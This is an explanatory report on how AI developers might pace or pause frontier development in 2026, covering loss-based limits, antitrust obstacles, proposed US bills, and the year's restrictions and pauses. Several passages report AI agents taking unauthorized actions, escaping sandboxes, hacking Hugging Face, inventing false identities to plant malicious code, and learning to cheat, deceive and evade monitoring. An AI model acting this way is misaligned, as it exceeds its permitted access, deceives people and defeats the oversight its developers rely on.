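OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the main measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. Developers usually track it as *pretraining loss*, the same measurement on a different scale. It applies to a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict large amounts of text, but before reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to teach it skills such as writing code.

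*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how developers could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross the next limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Because no model would have to fail a dangerous-capability test first, the limits could make developers slow down before a danger appeared. Each developer would still need to know that its rivals had measured their models honestly and reached the milestone.

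Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He also quotes a commenter from METR who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to a limit on computing power alone, since much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

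Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it made a poor limit by itself, because it misses much of what makes models capable, developers can game it easily, and a loss limit would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

Figures that Anthropic published for four OpenAI models support the first objection. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) reports them with the models' scores on Anthropic's own index of general capability.

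| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. The first three models had almost the same loss but differed by 22 points, because loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. So loss would also be a poor way to decide which rival models count as similar during a pause.

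The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could also make models less safe. It would give developers reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where models can learn to collect rewards by cheating. The same article cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

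According to 极客慢生活, Kaplan wanted any system for pacing AI to consider several measures, including a model's overall ability after all its training and its tendency to evade monitoring. A shared tester could help by scoring every developer's pretrained model on the same private text, then testing the finished models for dangerous abilities. Developers would have to give the tester both versions.

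## Would the law allow developers to pause together, or could it require them to?

American law lets a developer stop work on a model whenever it likes, and Congress could order every developer to stop. A promise between competitors to stop together is legally much riskier, but that promise is what would let each developer count on the others to stop.

The risk comes from antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all enforce it, but private parties bring most antitrust suits, as Felstead notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). A private plaintiff who wins can collect treble damages, so if subscribers proved that an unlawful pause had cost them $100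 million, the developers would owe them $300 million.

### Why a pause can look like a cartel

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are *illegal per se*, which means the defendants lose once the plaintiff proves that the agreement exists, whatever their reasons for making it. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output are usually illegal per se.

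If Ash and Birch agree to hold back their new models for three months, their customers will have less to buy. A court might therefore treat the agreement like one between two mining companies to stop digging for three months.

In June 2026, Felstead ranked Alaga and Schuett's versions of a pause by antitrust risk. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because a company that acts alone has made no agreement. A direct contract between developers is the riskiest, since a court could treat it as a bare limit on output. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor fall in between. A pause required by statute is safe, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

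In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help. That acceptance could create an agreement between competitors under which one withdraws its product.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. The main precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade members to bid against each other on price, and the society argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It reasoned that Congress had already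 decided that competition produces better results, so an industry could not defend itself by saying that competition was too dangerous. Ash and Birch would be making nearly the same argument if they told a court that competition was pushing them to release dangerous models.

### The better the pause, the stronger the evidence

Ash can rely on Birch only if Birch has committed to pausing, has to report a failed test, lets somebody check that work has stopped, and faces a penalty if it carries on. Felstead sees these terms as the central difficulty because they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what was in it. The companies could drop the penalty or leave the promise unwritten, but then Ash would have less reason to trust Birch.

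The threat of a lawsuit also changes the assurance game, in which holding together was worth 4 to each company and releasing alone was worth 3. If holding together brings expected legal costs of 0.5, it is worth only 3.5, and Ash has to be 80% sure that Birch will hold, instead of two-thirds sure, before it makes sense for Ash to hold too. If the expected costs rise above 1, releasing alone is better even for a company that is certain its rival will hold, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

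In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They alleged possible harm to paying subscribers. Whatever its merits, the suit shows that companies can face a claim over a slowdown even if no federal agency objects.

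### How a pause might survive in court

Developers would first have to persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied it even though the colleges had restricted output, because sports teams can't offer a contest without agreeing on some rules. Felstead thinks a mutual auditor that used objective tests, with no discretion over the result, could support a similar argument for AI. But unlike sports teams, developers can already sell their product without such an agreement. The college association also lost its case even under the rule of reason.

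Developers could also argue that AI differs from engineering because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the company responsible. Felstead acknowledges that a court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that starts only after a failed test. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so a court could decide that the two cases differ only in scale.

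Other kinds of safety work carry less legal risk. Felstead expects courts would probably uphold most joint testing and sharing of incident reports. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already guarantees the rule of reason for many joint research contracts and lets the partners limit damages to the actual loss. In the example above, that would cut damages from $300 million to $100 million.

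A pause probably falls outside that protection, because the act excludes agreements that restrict how a partner markets, distributes or provides a product. The exclusion could also affect agreements on safeguards. For example, Ash and Birch would be doing research if they jointly designed a test for jailbreaks, but an agreement to sell their strongest models only to approved customers would restrict distribution, even if neither company paused its work.

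### What a government tester changes

Suppose CAISI finds that models from Ash and Birch have both crossed a threshold for hacking. The legal position depends on what happens next.

If CAISI publishes the result and each company decides by itself to hold back, the legal risk is low. This is true even if Ash holds back because it expects Birch to read the same report and do the same. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat this kind of tacit coordination as a violation of Section 1. A public announcement is unusually valuable because it can create common knowledge without the companies communicating. But Ash still has no promise from Birch, and if the two chief executives call each other to make sure, the call could become evidence of an agreement.

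If the companies agree among themselves to pause, the government's test result helps them only a little. They can show that neither of them chose the test or invented the danger, which makes the pause look less like a pretext. But the agreement to stop selling the models is still the companies' own, because CAISI only reported a test result.

A government request to hold back falls between these cases. A plaintiff may struggle to show that the companies agreed with each other if each responds separately, but would have an easier time if they work out a common response. Because a request isn't binding, a company can't defend itself by saying it was required to comply. The officials who made the request would be unlikely to sue companies for complying, but state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to, and so can private plaintiffs.

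A binding legal order gives the clearest protection and reduces the need for trust. In the assurance game, a fine of more than 2 for releasing makes holding the better choice whatever the rival does. Ash then no longer has to guess what Birch thinks and only has to believe that the government will collect the fine.

A government tester can also replace some of the direct communication between competitors. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have feared antitrust scrutiny. A government institute can test both companies' unreleased models without showing either company the other's.

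Private warnings carry more legal risk. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, reports that the Justice Department has argued that sharing information can violate Section 1 even without an agreement to fix prices, and even when the information is combined so that it identifies no particular competitor. A warning that reveals an expected release date would be riskier than one that only describes a jailbreak. In the last section's invented case, the meeting that Ash called would have been the quickest way to create common knowledge, but it might also have given a plaintiff evidence of an agreement.

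### Asking for guidance or an exemption

In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidance for companies on working with competitors. In February 2026, they opened a joint inquiry into replacing it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the FTC asked which topics and new technologies needed guidance, giving information sharing as an example, and the comment period ran until May 21 after an extension.

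Several groups used the inquiry to ask for help with AI safety. CEI, a free-market think tank, wanted safe harbors, meaning conditions under which a company knows it is protected. The Mercatus Center proposed that the agencies ordinarily apply the rule of reason to coordination on safety testing. The International Center for Law & Economics warned that uncertainty was discouraging joint evaluations. Its submission relied partly on Felstead's March article, so it is not independent evidence that developers have held back.

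Experts were still asking for guidance in November. Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for agreements to slow AI, but many wanted the agencies to explain how they would judge such agreements. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department responds to a company's description of a planned arrangement. One specialist said the agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all, and thought *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it.

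Developers have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, but he doubted the companies' sincerity in seeking regulation and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

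Congress could pass a narrower law. Felstead suggests amending the 1993 research act to allow limits on output that respond to a specific danger, through a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. He also points to a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI would protect a warning from Ash to Birch, but a pause would need separate protection.

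### Bills that would let the government stop a model

Three bills would avoid the antitrust problem by giving the decision to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none had become law. Two other proposals would also give officials power over individual models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes one. The other is a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico obtained, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

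| Proposal | Who tests | Who could stop a model, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | The government, if the model is dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | Led by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | The government, by refusing the approval that every advanced model would need before release | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
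| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not a testing bill | The Department of Homeland Security, in certain emergencies | Introduced in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | The government, if there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Anthropic said in October that it would revise the draft |

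The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a coordinated pause. The bill would let CAISI require developers to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Government evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally, which would close a large gap in today's pre-deployment testing. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

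The other bills would mostly regulate one model at a time. If CAISI's tests led the government to block Ash's model, Birch could keep selling a similar one until somebody tested it too. A regulator that applied the same standard to both would probably block Birch's model as well, but which company lost more business could depend on whose model was tested first.

How much evidence the government needs also matters. Anthropic's draft would count only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. In the last section's invented case, Ash's model raised beginners' success at a simulated biological attack from 10% to 40%. That is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but the company could argue that the risk was not imminent because nobody was about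 to use it. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim thinks the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic promised its revision after such criticism.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act has since lost its original Republican lead, Jay Obernolte, although Trahan says they are still talking. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

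Clark's *Import AI 465* describes a July proposal by Google DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, for a standards body that would develop tests and work with federal agencies and national laboratories to run them. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the government could formalize the arrangement, which would make the shared tester compulsory.

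### Britain's voluntary system

Britain has not made testing compulsory either. On July 8, 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, but pointed out that UK AISI was already receiving recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported his remarks in August. The following month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI early access, which weakened the minister's argument for relying on voluntary access.

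A further difficulty is that agents took unauthorized actions during UK AISI's own tests. In 122 test runs in late July, they took 19 such actions, 17 of them by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to win over the person in charge. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no real-world harm. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do.

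A British law would have to define what it covers, because a model may pass a test when it can only answer questions but fail the same test when it has tools, passwords and an internet connection. Compulsory testing would also mean more tests with this kind of access, so the law would need safety rules for the tester as well as the developer.

### The case against compulsion

Compulsory testing takes time and money, and a wrong result could keep a useful model off the market. Blocking a model that can hack would also keep it from people who would have used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. A short review would do less harm than an open-ended halt, but a developer can't plan around either unless it knows how long the government may take.

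Officials could also make mistakes or abuse their power. Under the voluntary scheme in the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this because no outside expert can catch an error. The consequences would be much worse if the same official could block a release, since a company that had fallen out of favor would struggle to show that a secret test was unfair. The Federation proposes that independent research centers assess models, with government agencies keeping the final decision. A right of appeal for companies would also help.

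The most important objection to a long pause is that American law can't stop developers abroad. In July, UK AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had roughly the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, Clark reports. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A 30-day review would use up only a small part of the current lead. But if the government held back American models for a year, foreign developers might publish the weights of equally capable ones in the meantime.

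A voluntary pause has the same weakness, and it also leaves out any American developer that refuses to join. For that reason, Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation should require independent monitors for every company. Governments would have to agree with one another to cover foreign developers as well. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

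## What happened in 2026 when several developers' models reached the same hacking ability?

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's simulated network attack within weeks of each other. Anthropic did not release its model to the public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly and restricted only a version trained for security work. Over the following months, the US government intervened twice to limit access to new models, and both companies paused some of their training.

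Developers can behave similarly without coordinating. Two companies may restrict their models because each expects the other to do so, but they may also have found the same danger separately or be responding to the same officials. The order of events and the reasons people gave at the time can help distinguish these explanations.

### Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access

Anthropic announced on April 7 that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this decision to the company's own findings. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organizations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical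 software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It had discussed the model with US officials but cited no government test as a reason for withholding it.

The partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, but not OpenAI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models themselves, and the partnership let them try a rival's model directly, which would teach them more than a published score.

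OpenAI restricted its own security models less tightly. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers to different groups of users, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic also briefed staff of a House committee in separate classified sessions. As in the tester's private meetings with Ash and Birch, the same people heard from both companies, but neither company heard the other.

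On May 7, OpenAI began giving vetted security teams GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer security requests. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, describes a three-tier permission system. It also cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just dismissed Anthropic's restricted release as "fear-based marketing". Altman evidently did not see Anthropic's restraint as part of an arrangement that OpenAI should join.

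By then UK AISI had published similar results for GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described the two models as matching. Each company could expect the other to know this, so the ability was close to common knowledge. They still responded differently, with OpenAI leaving GPT-5.5 on the market and Anthropic keeping Mythos Preview restricted.

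### The June order and the export controls

Mythos had more effect on the government. It led the Trump administration to speed up its work on AI and cybersecurity, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Officials also wanted more federal agencies to have the model so they could look for flaws in their own networks.

The executive order of June 2 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop the classified hacking benchmark and a voluntary framework for early access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model qualified as a covered frontier model, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners who would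 receive it next. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* adds that officials could share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". This allowed officials to tell several companies that their models had reached the same level, but the order did not require them to.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic said that to comply, it had to switch off both models for every customer.

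The government did not publish its evidence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details, and officials offered only verbal evidence of one jailbreak. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

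Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which has a confidential channel for sharing jailbreaks. Neither Amazon nor the FMF has said publicly whether Amazon also used that channel.

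Shared testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch. The US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, and none found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. There is no public report that any of their results led to the order.

Some observers thought the order had more to do with politics than with hacking. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an existing dispute in which the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused its contract terms. If the order was partly a punishment, it is poor evidence of how the government would treat other developers with equally capable models.

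If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order also held Anthropic back while its rival sold a model that could do the same thing. Developers fear this outcome in the assurance game, although Anthropic had not chosen to hold back. Anthropic argued in its defense that Fable 5's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already on the market. A weakness of this argument is that each company's release makes the next one easier to justify, which the FMF calls risk creep.

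Lutnick later wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and Mythos was available again on a limited basis by late June, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The administration restored access to both models after weeks of negotiations.

### The White House asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices, one led by the national cyber director and the other in charge of science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. A source told Axios that the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). CNN's source said that OpenAI and the administration both considered it "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

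This is the clearest case in 2026 of officials using one developer's capability as a reason to restrict another developer's model. Anthropic had no reported part in the decision. The Information noted that Anthropic had similarly restricted Mythos in April, but Anthropic did so by choice, while OpenAI was responding to a request.

GPT-5.6 had not reached OpenAI's own threshold for stopping. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but never produced a working one. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. The White House had instead compared it with a rival's model, and had not published what result would lead to restrictions.

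OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. It had expected a staged release, but not a requirement that officials approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. OpenAI said it was cooperating because this was the best route to a wider release, but that such a process should not become the long-term default.

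CAISI then did more testing, with OpenAI's technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on July 9, ending the restrictions after 13 days. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right that the June order created no licensing requirement. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic's models off the market, so it had reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. CAISI's testing helped end a restriction that the White House had started, so it probably affected when the public got GPT-5.6. Rivals could see that officials were satisfied, but they couldn't see what result had led to that decision.

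### Gold Eagle and the August framework

In July, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, which it described as a clearinghouse that receives reports of software flaws and coordinates their repair. CNBC, citing unnamed sources, reported that the program would also let the White House decide which companies could use new AI models, a claim repeated in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve AI releases and that participation was voluntary.

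The published descriptions support the narrower account. The White House announcement does not mention approving customers, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats the work on software flaws as separate from early access to models. The two subjects overlap, because CyberScoop reported that officials said they would use closed models, including Mythos, to find flaws. If officials did approve both companies' customer lists, any similarity between the lists would be evidence of government direction rather than coordination between the companies.

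On August 3, a White House official said that the administration had finalized the voluntary hacking tests. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official did not immediately explain what the tests measured or how the government would report results. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests the next day, and reportedly invited OpenAI and Google too. If all three attended, they could learn about the procedure together, as Ash and Birch did at the tester's joint announcement. Nobody reported that officials would share each company's scores with the others.

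The tests were for the most advanced American models and would do little about open-weight models from abroad. A list of approved customers cannot restrict a model that anyone can download. OpenAI did not want frontier safety rules to be used to restrict open-weight models. Writing for the company in September, Lehane (2026) argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that most open-weight models do not compete at the frontier.

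### OpenAI pauses twice

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents escaped their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, during a test in July and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately halted runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published this account on August 18.

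A second reason in the account is that on August 7, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes this level as the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at that level.

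Astra is the best example from 2026 of a company slowing its work because its own tests suggested that a model had crossed a capability threshold. However, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of the two-week pause to late July. If that is right, the Astra result came too late to cause the pause, but it could still explain why OpenAI kept some work on hold afterwards and required its strictest safeguards for Astra. OpenAI cited no UK AISI or CAISI result for either decision.

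The second pause began with another escape. On September 20, an agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

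OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. This was an argument from control, and the escape disproved one of its assumptions. OpenAI said it would resume after checking that it had closed the gap and attacking the system further to look for other gaps. It set and applied these conditions itself. Its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

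### Did a rival stop in response?

Anthropic at first said it did not need to stop work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. It made that statement on August 14, four days before OpenAI described its own pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. The two companies had also made different promises. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic had once agreed to pause if it discovered certain capabilities, but weakened that language in February.

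On September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work after all. Its agents had also taken unauthorized actions, which it had reported in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says the company stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also suspended reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks. Anthropic said it needed the time to install live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, and did not present the pauses as a response to OpenAI's.

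The two companies were therefore probably holding back some training at the same time, but without common knowledge of it. Axios reported that Altman had mentioned OpenAI's pause by the end of July, so Anthropic could have known about it. OpenAI could not have learned about Anthropic's pause from any public announcement until September.

Neither company seems to have needed assurance that the other would pause too. A developer whose agents have just broken into somebody else's computers has reason to stop and repair its defenses whatever its rivals do, because it may face lawsuits, lose staff or suffer another attack if it carries on. These pauses do not show that either company would give up a profitable release if it were confident that its rival would do the same.

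A finding by UK AISI may have contributed to Anthropic's pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) includes Mythos 5's unauthorized actions during the institute's tests among the incidents that led to the pause. Axios mentions those tests separately from the three incidents Anthropic had disclosed. The finding also covered OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unauthorized actions. But it concerned what the models did when they had internet access, not whether they had crossed the same hacking threshold.

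Some people in the industry credited "Pacing the Frontier", the July petition in which AI company employees asked the US government for a way to slow development. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours. The petition could have made each company more confident that the other wanted to slow down. But it didn't specify what either should do after a particular test result, and in September OpenAI was still calling for shared standards on when to slow or stop.

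No rival is known to have joined OpenAI's second pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press story, mentions none, although it notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The table sets out what prompted each decision, using the reasons people gave publicly.

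| Decision | Who decided | Main evidence cited | Known role of a shared tester | Was a rival's model a stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Flaws the model had found | None cited | No |
| Suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department | A reported jailbreak | Tested Fable 5's safeguards earlier | No |
| Limit GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | "Mythos-like" capability | CAISI tested the model before the limits ended | Yes |
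| First OpenAI pause, July to August | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack and tests of Astra | None cited | No |
| Partial Anthropic pauses, summer | Anthropic | Unauthorized actions by its agents | UK AISI's finding may have contributed | No |
| Second OpenAI pause, September | OpenAI | An agent's escape to the internet | None cited | No |

No public account of these decisions describes an agreement between developers. Only the limits on GPT-5.6 clearly depended on a comparison with another company's model, and officials asked for those limits.

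### Similar safeguards without an agreement

The companies' access rules became more alike over the year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access in spring | Mythos Preview, for selected partners and maintainers of critical software | GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, for approved security users |
| Public access in spring | No access to Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
| Government intervention in June | An order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | A request that limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at first |
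| Tiers of access for security work | Three, announced in October | Three, reported in May |

Anthropic's October program lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, with fewer automatic blocks on their work. OpenAI had a similar system in May. Shared testing doesn't seem to explain the similarity, because OpenAI was already using tiers for GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, before UK AISI had reported GPT-5.5's success on its simulated attack. Anthropic also mentioned plans for its program in April.

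A simpler explanation is that both companies had the same problem, because a model that finds software flaws is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. A developer that wants to sell to the first group without helping the second has good reason to check who its customers are. Pressure from Washington may also have made the companies' approaches more similar. The case for shared testing would be stronger if OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.5 after UK AISI found it comparable to a model that Anthropic was withholding.

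The companies also adopted similar safeguards for their own research. Both cut off more of their systems from the internet and built monitors to catch agents trying to escape. OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. If staff can't rule out a false alarm in the next 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. Anthropic's monitor can block an action and end the task automatically. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

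Similar accidents can explain most of these changes. But outside reviewers may have helped the companies learn from each other's mistakes, because both companies asked METR to examine what had gone wrong in their incidents. They did not give METR the power to stop them, which a mutual auditor would have.

These safeguards may last longer than the pauses did. A developer can keep monitoring its models after training resumes, and monitoring gives it some protection even if its rivals do nothing. But each company judged for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic cited its safeguards to argue that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's.

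### The critics and the replies

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, opposed the government's restrictions because he thought they would help China. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, he wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He argued that other countries would not follow American rules, so the United States would only slow itself down. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, made the related argument that labs improve quickly because they keep overtaking one another.

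Axios reported in June that two security evaluations showed Chinese systems were as good at hacking as the best American ones, which would support Sacks's objection. But UK AISI and CAISI found in July that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models. The limits on GPT-5.6 also lasted less than two weeks, a small fraction of the lead that UK AISI estimated for closed models. Sacks's objection is more persuasive against long restrictions, or against frequent ones whose length companies can't predict.

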